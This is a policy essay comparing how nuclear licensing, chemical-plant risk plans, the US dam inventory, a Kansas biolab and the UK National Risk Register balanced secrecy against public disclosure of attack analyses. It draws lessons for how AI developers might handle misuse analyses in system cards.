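In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals, including one that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of dying promptly in an accident. The goals excluded sabotage because the NRC saw no basis for measuring that risk, but the NRC also said it intended to keep the risk at its present, very low level. It is hard to see how anyone could check this without a way to measure the risk.

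In *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* (1989), a local group argued before the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the environmental review of a nuclear plant near Philadelphia should have covered sabotage. The court disagreed, because the group had not proposed a way to analyse the risk meaningfully without a probability. Judge Scirica dissented on this point. The court's requirement was hard for outsiders to meet, since the people best able to propose a method were those with access to secret information about attackers and defences.

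### The NRC's four reasons

In December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks, Pacific Gas & Electric applied to store used fuel in steel and concrete casks at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local non-profit, asked the NRC to include a terrorist attack in the environmental review, as did the Sierra Club and a local resident. The NRC refused, for four reasons it had given in an earlier case about a storage site in Utah:

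1. An attack is too far removed from the natural or expected consequences of granting a licence.
2. Nobody can determine the risk, so an analysis would probably be meaningless.
3. NEPA does not require a "worst-case" analysis.
4. NEPA's public process is the wrong place for sensitive security issues.

In 2006 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that all four were unreasonable grounds for refusing to consider attacks at all.

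The court treated causation as a question of whether an attack was so "remote and highly speculative" that the NRC could ignore it. The NRC had declared that it was but had not answered the group's claim that the casks would be a prime target. Yet the agency was carrying out a "top to bottom" review of security against the same threat, and since 1977 it had required plants to plan for a defined attack.

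In its Supreme Court brief in *Pacific Gas & Elec. Co. v. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace*, the Department of Justice contested this reasoning. It argued that the terrorist's crime, not the licence, would cause the damage, just as buying a valuable watch doesn't cause its theft. It also argued that taking precautions against an unlikely event doesn't make the event likelier. The second point is sound and weakens the court's charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that an attack is too speculative to analyse, especially when the agency is already analysing it.

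The court was more critical of the NRC's claim that it couldn't determine the risk. It said that an agency can study likely weapons, weak points and releases of radioactive material without knowing the probability of an attack. In 1983 the NRC had itself recommended expert judgement for hazards with little data, including sabotage. The judges also quoted Scirica's dissent, in which he found no law that let the NRC ignore a risk because it couldn't put a number on it.

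The NRC was right that NEPA no longer required a worst-case analysis, but the group had asked for the range of effects likely to follow a successful attack, not for the worst case. A study of house fires, for instance, can describe the usual damage without covering a fire that destroys the whole city.

### Analysing an attack without publishing the analysis

Of the NRC's arguments, the one from secrecy is closest to the case for leaving deliberate misuse out of public AI risk assessments. The Ninth Circuit accepted that some information had to stay secret, but held that the agency still had to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack.

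The court relied on *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981). The Navy had built a facility in Hawaii that could store nuclear weapons, and objectors wanted an environmental impact statement. Whether any weapons were there was classified, so even admitting that such a statement existed would have revealed a secret. The Supreme Court ruled that the Navy didn't have to publish one, but that if it proposed to store weapons there, it still had to study the environmental effects and consider them in its decision.

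NEPA can require an agency to study environmental effects without publishing the study, because the two duties serve different purposes. Studying the effects helps the agency make a better decision, and publishing the study informs the public. Congress made the duty to publish subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts classified and certain other protected material, but it made no such exception to the duty to study.

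The Ninth Circuit added that the public can also contribute information. A resident may know about a road, a blind spot or a piece of research that the agency has missed, and the agency can listen without disclosing anything in return. The NRC had not explained why it was unwilling to hear from the group. The court concluded that security concerns could justify changing the procedure but not eliminating it.

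The NRC did consider attacks, but its security staff studied them in private. The Department of Justice argued that an environmental analysis would only divert resources from that work. But security staff mostly ask how to protect a facility, whereas an environmental review also considers alternatives, including not building it. A security study may therefore not cover everything an environmental review should.

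In *Weinberger*, however, nobody outside the government could tell whether the Navy had done the analysis it was required to do. The judges couldn't learn whether the Navy was storing weapons, so they called its compliance "beyond judicial scrutiny".

### What the NRC published about Diablo Canyon

After the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2007, the NRC's commissioners told their staff to assess an attack on the casks. According to a later NRC filing, they expected the staff to use information already in agency records. The staff responded with the *Supplement to the Environmental Assessment and Final Finding of No Significant Impact* (2007), whose main text is about nine pages long. The table shows how the supplement divided the material.

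| Subject | Published | Withheld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks considered | A large aircraft impact and ground assaults | The specific scenarios |
| Casks | Steel shells around 30 inches of concrete, weighing up to 170 tons when full | Test results for an aircraft impact and an explosion |
| Radioactive release | Only a small fraction would be fine enough to travel | The amount assumed |
| Harm to the nearest resident | A dose below 5 rem | Some of the figures behind it |
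| Site security | General measures, such as patrols, barriers and screening of staff | The details for each site |

A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and 5 rem is the yearly limit for an adult who works with radiation. The staff first used general assumptions about the weather. Using Diablo Canyon's own weather would lower the dose by a factor of 10 to 100, to below 0.5 rem. The staff concluded that an attack would have no significant environmental effect, so they did not write a full impact statement.

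Readers could see the conclusion and what kind of evidence supported it, but they couldn't repeat the calculation without knowing the amount of material released. Many of the 32 comments on the draft were complaints that it left out credible attacks, including ones with anti-tank missiles or a small aircraft full of explosives. The staff replied that they had chosen the scenarios with help from intelligence and police agencies and couldn't disclose more.

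One complaint did lead to more disclosure. Commenters had asked for sources, and the final version lists three classified studies by title, including one on the response of the casks to "a Large Explosive Charge Blast". Such a title lets critics know that somebody has studied the question while giving attackers almost no information. An AI developer could also list the titles of its withheld tests.

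### The dispute over a closed hearing

Mothers for Peace asked for access to the withheld studies in a closed hearing. The NRC refused, but it ordered its staff to release everything that the Freedom of Information Act didn't exempt, and to list what they had withheld and the exemption for each item, so that the group could dispute it.

In the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2008), three of the four commissioners rejected the group's remaining objections. They reasoned that the number of imaginable attacks is practically unlimited and that no one could argue about them meaningfully without disclosing secrets. They thought the risk of disclosure outweighed the benefit even under a protective order. They said they had read the secret documents and found the choice of attacks reasonable.

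The fourth commissioner, Gregory Jaczko, dissented and proposed showing the material to representatives of each side with suitable clearances, as the agency had done in a few earlier cases. He argued that *Weinberger* was a poor precedent because everybody knew that Diablo Canyon would store used fuel. He also doubted the commissioners' private check, since they had set up no process for reviewing the material together and, as far as he knew, had never discussed what they found.

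His most telling example came from the public hearing, where he asked about a fire in the zirconium metal around the fuel. Mothers for Peace had raised such a fire as a possible result of an attack. The staff first said they couldn't discuss it because the information was protected. Later, by his account, they admitted that they couldn't answer his technical question without hiring a contractor, which their claim of secrecy had hidden.

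Outsiders also found a possible weakness without seeing any secret information. The group objected that the assessment ignored contamination of the surrounding land, and a lawyer for the staff conceded that they "did not explicitly do an analysis of land contamination". Both sides agreed that projecting it in detail would require a different computer program. The majority replied that the calculated dose already included radiation from the ground and was too small to matter. The argument concerned the consequences of an attack and would not have helped anyone carry one out.

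The group lost its appeal in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011). The Ninth Circuit held that neither NEPA nor the Atomic Energy Act requires a closed hearing, and that the NRC could reasonably decide that holding one was too risky. The court saw no basis in *Weinberger* for treating a party to the case differently from the general public. The group had won a requirement that the NRC analyse attacks, but not the right to check the full analysis, even in private.

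An agency may also face no real penalty for withholding too much. In a 2017 case about a Navy wharf for maintaining nuclear missiles, the Ninth Circuit found that the Navy had disclosed too little in its environmental impact statement. The court still let the project stand because fuller disclosure would not have improved public participation or changed the Navy's decision, according to Perkins Coie's *NEPA Violations Did Not Undermine Validity of EIS for Nuclear Missile Maintenance* (2017).

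### A contrary ruling in New Jersey

New Jersey wanted the NRC to study an aircraft attack on the Oyster Creek plant before renewing the plant's licence. The Third Circuit ruled against the state on 31 March 2009, and Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) noted that the ruling put the two appeals courts in conflict. Within two weeks, the industry's trade body sent the ruling in a letter to the licensing boards for Yucca Mountain, the proposed national waste store (Bauser, *Recent Court of Appeals Decision in New Jersey Dep't. of Environmental Protection*, 2009).

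The Third Circuit gave two independent grounds for its decision. It held that NEPA covers only effects with a "reasonably close causal relationship" to the agency's decision, and that a terrorist attack does not have that relationship to renewing a licence. It also held that the NRC had already done enough. In a 1996 study of all American plants, the agency had concluded that the core damage and radioactive release from sabotage would be no worse than those from an accident starting inside the plant. New Jersey had offered no evidence against this.

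The second ground suggests a way to inform the public without describing an attack. If an accident and an attack would cause the same kind of release, an agency can publish a detailed accident analysis and say that an attack would be no worse. Readers then know roughly how severe a release could be, but they still have to trust the comparison, because it depends on how much damage the secret attack scenarios would do.

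A federal appeals court binds agencies only within its region, and the NRC chose not to follow the 2006 ruling elsewhere. In the Oyster Creek proceedings, the NRC licensing board had excluded terrorism from environmental review. People living near a plant in California can therefore expect a public assessment of an attack on that site, while people living near one in New Jersey get only the general study, a difference due to court jurisdiction rather than the level of danger.

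### The Energy Department's choice

The Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, faced the same question and decided differently. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group near the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, had challenged plans for a building at the lab where scientists would handle dangerous microbes. In October 2006 the Ninth Circuit sent the plans back so that the department could consider the possibility of a terrorist attack.

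In December 2006, the department told its offices to consider intentional destructive acts in all their environmental reviews, nuclear or not, though it could have confined the change to western states. The group sued again over the revised Livermore assessment and lost. According to InforMEA, an online database of environmental law, the court held that the department had taken the necessary "hard look" at an attack.

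This is decent evidence that an agency with many secrets can make such analyses routine. It doesn't show that the analyses are good, because courts mostly check whether an agency has considered a subject and explained its reasoning, and leave technical judgements to the agency's experts.

### Changes since 2025

The law has since moved in the agencies' favour. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies about which effects a NEPA review must cover. The same year, the White House council that had issued government-wide NEPA regulations withdrew them, including one the Ninth Circuit had relied on in rejecting the NRC's argument about worst cases.

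Neither change overruled the 2006 decision, but an agency that wanted to drop terrorism from its reviews would now have better arguments. A May 2025 executive order also required the NRC to rewrite its regulations, including those on environmental review and plant security, and to issue final rules by November 2026.

### The separate security system

The NRC had some justification for leaving attacks out of its public reviews, because it dealt with them elsewhere. Its security system starts from the design basis threat, a description of the attack that a plant must be able to defeat, including the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics. The published rule describes these in general terms, and the exact numbers are secret.

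The design basis threat also limits a power company's responsibility. The company's guards must stop the attackers described in it, while the government deals with anything stronger. Critics complained that the 2007 revision didn't require plants to defend themselves against aircraft. In *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009), the Ninth Circuit let the NRC leave that threat to the armed forces and aviation security, though one judge dissented in part.

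Much of the detail is Safeguards Information, a legal category for unclassified security material that the NRC must still protect. A person normally needs a background check and a good reason to see it. ("Safeguards" here means guards, fences and alarms, not an AI model's refusals and classifiers.)

The NRC also tests whether the defences work. It inspects the plants and, at least every three years, stages a mock attack on each one. It can also change rules it finds inadequate. In October 2002, for example, it ordered every operating storage site to adopt extra measures. The public sees only general results of the tests, but officials independent of the power company see the rest and can act on it.

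### How far the comparison with AI holds

The watch argument works badly for an AI developer because a misused model is one of the attacker's tools, while a reactor is the attacker's target. The developer is more like a shop that sells a burglar his crowbar. The argument fits better when thieves steal a model's weights, since the model is then the target.

The chance of an attack is also hard to estimate for AI releases, but the solution used in nuclear licensing applies there too. The NRC's staff assumed that terrorists would attempt the attack and succeed, then calculated the harm. An uplift trial likewise assumes that someone will attempt misuse, so neither method requires a forecast of how many people will want to try.

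An AI company can reasonably say that it can't resist a hostile state alone, as Anthropic has said of its own security. That argument doesn't apply to novices and small groups, who are the main concern in many misuse analyses. They resemble the attackers in the design basis threat, whom a nuclear power company must defeat on its own.

Leaving misuse out of an AI system card removes more information than leaving sabotage out of a reactor's environmental review. A reactor's neighbours can learn from a study of accidents roughly what sabotage could do to them, but readers of an AI company's accident analysis learn nothing about whether its model would help someone make a pathogen.

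The need for secrecy does apply to AI releases, though less strongly to a chatbot's classifier, which is easier to probe than a reactor's guards. Under *Weinberger*, secrecy can justify withholding an analysis but never skipping it. *Weinberger* interprets a statute about federal agencies, so it doesn't bind AI companies, but its reasoning applies to them just as well.

The biggest difference from AI is that nuclear plants have a regulator, the NRC, which decides whether a plant may run, defines the attack it must resist, reads the secret analysis, tests the guards and orders improvements. The EU's AI Office is the closest equivalent for AI because it sees signatories' full model reports, but it doesn't license developers. No American body licenses developers or is entitled to receive such reports. An American developer that cited nuclear licensing as a precedent for withholding its misuse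 analysis would therefore be copying the secrecy without the regulator that is supposed to compensate for it.

The Diablo Canyon case suggests that even when there is a regulator, someone outside the organisation should be able to question the secret part of a risk assessment. If an AI company says it can't discuss a weakness in its classifier, a confidential reviewer could find out whether the answer would be dangerous to publish or the company never ran the test.

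## Chemical plants, dams, laboratories and national risk registers

The regulator's full studies of attacks on nuclear sites were never public. But American agencies had already published, or were about to publish, information about chemical plants and dams when officials decided it might help terrorists.

### Worst-case releases from chemical plants

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a programme under the Clean Air Act that requires American sites holding more than a set amount of certain dangerous chemicals to prepare a risk management plan. Each plan includes an offsite consequence analysis, which estimates how far the chemical could spread beyond the site in a worst-case release. For toxic chemicals, 90% of these distances are six miles or less, according to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to change the programme's rules.

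The analyses describe accidents, but a saboteur who opened a tank would cause much the same release as an accident that burst it. A saboteur could therefore use a complete set of analyses to find where an attack could do the most harm.

The plans were meant to be public, and by the late 1990s that could mean posting them on the internet. In 1999 Congress limited public access to the offsite consequence analyses through the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act. Two agencies then studied the question. The Department of Justice's *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000) examined the danger of posting the analyses online. According to EPA, it found that collecting already public data in one place helps criminals identify targets and concentrate on them.

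EPA assessed the benefits and found that publishing the plans would probably make accidents fewer and less severe. The Justice Department had already studied the harms, the other side of the inequality for a single passage, but somebody still had to weigh the two against each other.

The compromise was a set of federal reading rooms, where anyone may read the analyses on paper. Visitors can read the analyses for up to ten facilities a year anywhere in the country, plus those for any facility whose worst-case release could reach the district of the emergency planning committee where they live or work. State and local officials have separate access, and a company may publish its own analysis.

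The limit of ten makes it hard for one person to compile a list of targets. The programme covers nearly 12,000 facilities, according to EHN's *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure*, so one person would need about 1,200 years to read all the analyses. An organised group of 1,200 volunteers could do it in a year. In a 2000 newspaper article, *Internet, EPA and Terrorism?*, Logomasini complained that Congress should have banned everyone from posting the analyses online, and that the agencies' rule might well ensure that someone did.

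EPA also offers an online service that may suit most neighbours better than a reading room. According to EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information*, anyone can enter a street address and learn whether a chemical accident could affect it. This tells residents what they most need to know without giving an attacker the distances for every plant. An attacker could still enter thousands of addresses, but a website can detect and slow that kind of search.

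The reading rooms work less well. EPA admits that even large states have few of them and that they are generally not close to the communities at risk. It advises people who want more information to ask their local emergency planning committee, but up to a third of these committees may be inactive. A 2023 survey found 2,554 active committees and about 1,236 that were inactive or of unknown status.

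### The dispute over the rest of the plans

The worst-case analyses have stayed in the reading rooms since. Later arguments were about the parts of the plans that Congress had chosen not to restrict, such as chemical names, accident histories and emergency arrangements.

In 2017 EPA required companies to give such information to any member of the public within 45 days of a request. In 2019 it withdrew the requirement, saying the earlier rule had "underweighted security concerns". In 2024 it restored the requirement, but only for requests from people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant. On 1 March that year it also introduced a searchable online tool, with a map, that contains most of the unrestricted data.

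The tool lasted about 13 months. EPA took it down late on a Friday in April 2025, according to The Lever's *The Government's Chemical Disaster Tracking Tool Just Went Dark* (2025). The American Chemistry Council and other industry groups had asked EPA to remove it, citing security. By then the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a group that monitors government environmental data, had copied the plans. Its *Risk Management Plans* page still lets anyone read them and analyse the facilities, accidents and chemicals.

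So the removal mainly affected people who didn't know about the archived copy, such as residents looking for a nearby plant on EPA's website. An attacker planning for months had a good chance of finding the copy.

In February 2026 EPA proposed to bring the tool back without the map, with searches only by county or facility name. It thought this would balance public access against security. But a resident near a county boundary could miss a plant a mile away in the next county, and someone looking for targets could search one county after another. EPA also asked for comments on keeping the tool offline permanently.

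The Heritage Foundation (2026) argued that too much transparency can help terrorists and hostile states decide which infrastructure to attack. EDGI (2026) argued that EPA had not justified its proposed limits on the data and that they would endanger workers, firefighters and neighbours. It also pointed out that removing the data made it harder for the public to comment on the proposal. A company that consults the public about its redaction rule faces the same difficulty, because people who have never seen the kind of text it removes can't easily judge whether the rule is too strict.

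EPA's evidence gives little support to the restrictions. The agency wrote in its proposal that it was "not aware of any new data" linking publication of sensitive plan data to crime or deliberate releases. It cited a 2021 study documenting 84 deliberate incidents in the chemical and petrochemical industries. The study's database contained no terrorist events in North American process industries since the 1970s, excluding transport and pipelines.

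That record suggests that attacks are rare, but it can't show how publication changes the risk, because the most sensitive analyses have been hard to get since 1999 and the online tool existed for little more than a year. Even a long trial might not settle the question. If the yearly chance of an attack were 2% without publication and 4% with it, the chance of seeing no attack in ten years would be about 82% without publication and 66% with it. Ten years without an attack would therefore be more likely than not even if publication had doubled the risk. For the same reason, the absence of an attack after a detailed AI system card is published won't show that the card was harmless.

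The evidence for the benefits is a little better. EPA cites a 2020 review, which found that communities prepare better for disasters when they have information beforehand, and a 2025 update, which found improvements in people's knowledge and intention to act. Both concern emergency preparation in general, so they support telling neighbours what chemical a plant holds and what to do if it leaks, but not necessarily putting every plant on one national map.

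EPA changed its position in 2017, 2019, 2024 and 2025, and proposed changing it again in 2026. The agency said it had gained no new data about crime over the last of these changes. As of 22 July 2026, the tool was still offline and EPA had not issued its final rule.

### The American dam inventory

The US Army Corps of Engineers keeps a National Inventory of Dams, first published in 1975, according to WaterISAC, a group that shares security information among water utilities. The inventory now lists more than 90,000 dams. Many have a hazard rating, which describes the damage a failure would do. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, defines a dam as having high hazard potential if flooding from it would probably kill people downstream. The rating doesn't measure how likely the dam is to fail, which inspectors judge separately in a condition rating.

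SEJ's *NICAR To Publish Long-Suppressed National Inventory of Dams* (2015) recounts that the inventory was online for years until the Corps restricted it for security reasons after the attacks of September 2001. In 2007, on the advice of the National Dam Safety Review Board, the Corps blocked public access to the hazard ratings and to the name of the city nearest each dam. The public could also no longer download the whole database, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Journalists had long used it to report on dam safety. The Corps kept the full inventory, and the state and federal agencies that supply the data kept their own records.

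Hiding the name of the nearest city was hard to justify under RAND's test of uniqueness, because anyone can find it on an ordinary map. The map would also give an attacker a fair idea of the hazard rating, since a large dam just upstream of a town is obviously dangerous. But a journalist who wanted to count a state's high-hazard dams would have had to examine hundreds of maps to replace the missing ratings.

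The restrictions were lifted in stages. In 2015 a journalists' organisation, the National Institute for Computer-Assisted Reporting, was preparing to publish most of the inventory itself. With the 2018 edition, the Corps let users download data again. In 2021 it added condition ratings for more than 20,000 dams, according to the Associated Press story *While conditions can be checked on thousands of dams* (Hahne, 2022). By May 2022, both kinds of rating were available for more than a quarter of the 92,000 dams then listed (KNAU, 2022).

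A dam's condition rating is riskier to publish than its hazard rating, because an attacker often can't see a dam's weaknesses from outside. But the public rating is only a word or two, such as "poor", so it doesn't reveal where the concrete has cracked. It is still enough for people downstream to know they have reason to worry and for their representatives to know which dams need money.

Federal agencies and states may still keep some of the information confidential, and have done so for some of the country's biggest dams. Hoover Dam's entry, for example, gave its condition as "not available" in 2022. These dams could do the most damage if they failed, so the people most at risk may have the least information about the condition of the dam near them.

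The Corps took about 20 years to return to roughly the openness it had before 2001, and it went beyond that by publishing condition ratings. A long restriction on information does less harm for dams than for many other things, because a dam that was dangerous in 2007 and went unrepaired was probably still dangerous in 2021.

### The Kansas laboratory for animal diseases

A laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens has to consider both accidents, such as a failed filter, and deliberate acts, such as theft by an employee. The Department of Homeland Security planned the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Manhattan, Kansas, to study foot-and-mouth disease and other foreign animal diseases. It published an assessment of the site's risks but put its detailed analysis of attacks and security weaknesses in a separate threat and risk assessment marked "For Official Use Only".

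Congress asked the National Research Council, which gives the government scientific advice, to examine the published assessment. The council found many shortcomings in the original 2010 version. In its *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012), the council called the new version "a substantial improvement". It still found that the new version had a number of deficiencies and inadequately characterised the risks of operating the laboratory, according to Lab Manager.

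Their criticism is of the published site assessment, so readers can't tell from it whether the separate threat assessment was any good. Different people may have written the two documents, but a department that needed two rounds of criticism on one could easily have made mistakes in the other. A few reviewers with permission to read the threat assessment could have published a verdict on it as short as the one on the site assessment.

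The Energy Department added the risk of a terrorist attack to its public environmental assessment of a microbe laboratory at Livermore after losing in court.

### Britain's National Risk Register

The British government prepares a classified National Security Risk Assessment of the most serious dangers facing the country. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the "external version" of that assessment, for businesses, charities and emergency planners. The government has based the register directly on the classified document since 2023. It left highly sensitive information out of the 2023 edition in a small number of cases.

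The latest edition of the UK's National Risk Register came out on 14 July 2026 and includes 95 risks, from floods to attacks with chemical and nuclear weapons. Its handbook, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), describes the approach as "transparent by default" but also warns that some highly sensitive areas "are not published or individually listed". This warning is less informative than a redaction notice placed where text was removed, because readers learn that the register is incomplete but not which subjects are missing.

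One new entry is a cyberattack on water supplies. In the scenario described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, an attacker gets into the systems that control a water company's equipment and installs destructive software. The company can no longer monitor or control the equipment. A large population loses water and wastewater services, and recovery could take several months. The government puts the likelihood at 5% to 25% and rates the impact as "moderate", which means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds.

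A hospital manager can use this entry to decide how much water to store. An attacker learns that the government takes the possibility seriously, which he could have guessed from the news, but not which company is vulnerable or how to get in. A misuse analysis could describe a threat in about this much detail and still give critics a range of probabilities to dispute.

The numbers help because the words are ambiguous. According to the magazine, the register calls a likelihood of 5% to 25% "highly unlikely", while the government's guide calls the same range "High" for a future pandemic. A reader with only the words might think the two risks had very different likelihoods.

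Readers also need to know what period a probability covers. The government assesses accidents and natural disasters over five years but malicious acts over two, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 5% to 25% chance over two years would become about 12% to 51% over five. So over any given period, an attack is more likely than a flood in the same band of the register.

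Each entry describes a reasonable worst case, the worst plausible version of a risk after the government has excluded highly unlikely extremes. Experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies review the risks with government specialists, which brings in some outside criticism before publication. But the government picks the experts, and a member of the public who doubts the figure of 200 deaths can't check the classified assessment behind it.

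### The four cases compared

The chemical plans have two rows in the table because EPA treated the worst-case analyses differently from the rest.

| Case | Was the hazard analysed? | Who saw the full text? | What did the public see? | Did the restriction last? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical plants: worst cases | Yes, by each site | EPA, state and local officials, and visitors to reading rooms for a limited number of sites | The same text on paper; online, only whether an address is at risk | Yes, since 1999 |
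| Chemical plants: other plan data | Yes, by each site | EPA, and state and local officials | A searchable map in 2024–25; otherwise requests and reading rooms | EPA reversed it several times; the tool has been offline since April 2025 |
| Dams | Yes | The Corps, and the agencies that supply the data | For years, an inventory without hazard ratings | Mostly lifted by 2021, but not for some of the largest dams |
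| Kansas laboratory | Yes | Homeland Security, and people it authorised | The site assessment and outside reviews of it | Apparently |
| UK register | Yes | People with access to the classified assessment | A short scenario with ranges for likelihood and harm | Partly; the register became more open in 2023 |

In every case somebody analysed the hazard, so none of them is a precedent for skipping a misuse analysis.

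Outsiders copied the chemical plans before EPA withdrew them, and journalists prepared to publish the dam inventory while the Corps was still restricting it. A system card would be copied even faster, because thousands of people download it on the day of release. If the developer later deleted a dangerous sentence, anyone could compare the two versions and see what it was worried about. A developer therefore has to make its security decisions before publication.

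The rules for chemical plants depend heavily on geography. EPA can give more information to people within six miles of a plant, or answer a question about one address, because the danger has a known location. A pathogen made with an AI model's help could kill people on another continent who have never used the model, so its developer can't reserve the details for the people at risk. The developer could instead choose who gets the details by what they can do with them. It might, for example, tell public health laboratories more than it tells the public about which kinds of biological help a model gives.

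Neighbours of a chemical plant can also protect themselves by learning what the alarm sounds like, keeping their windows shut or moving house. A person who reads that an AI model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon can do very little for their own protection, so most of the benefit of publication for AI has to come from critics, customers and governments that put pressure on the developer.

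Limiting each reader to ten facilities a year protects the worst-case analyses only because there are thousands of facilities. Only a handful of companies make the most capable AI models, so anyone could read all their reports in a few days and rank the models by uplift. A reading room for misuse analyses might still deter attackers who want to stay anonymous, but limiting how many reports each visitor could read would add almost no protection.

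Details of a dam may remain useful to an attacker for decades, whereas a developer might repair a classifier in weeks and replace the model within a year. This makes permanent secrecy harder to defend for AI, except when people can download a model's weights and keep using the old version. But late disclosure is also less useful for AI. When the Corps published condition ratings in 2021, people could still use them to demand repairs to the same dams. A classifier's failure rate published 14 years after a model's release would be of only historical interest, so any deadline for publishing it should fall while people are still using the model.
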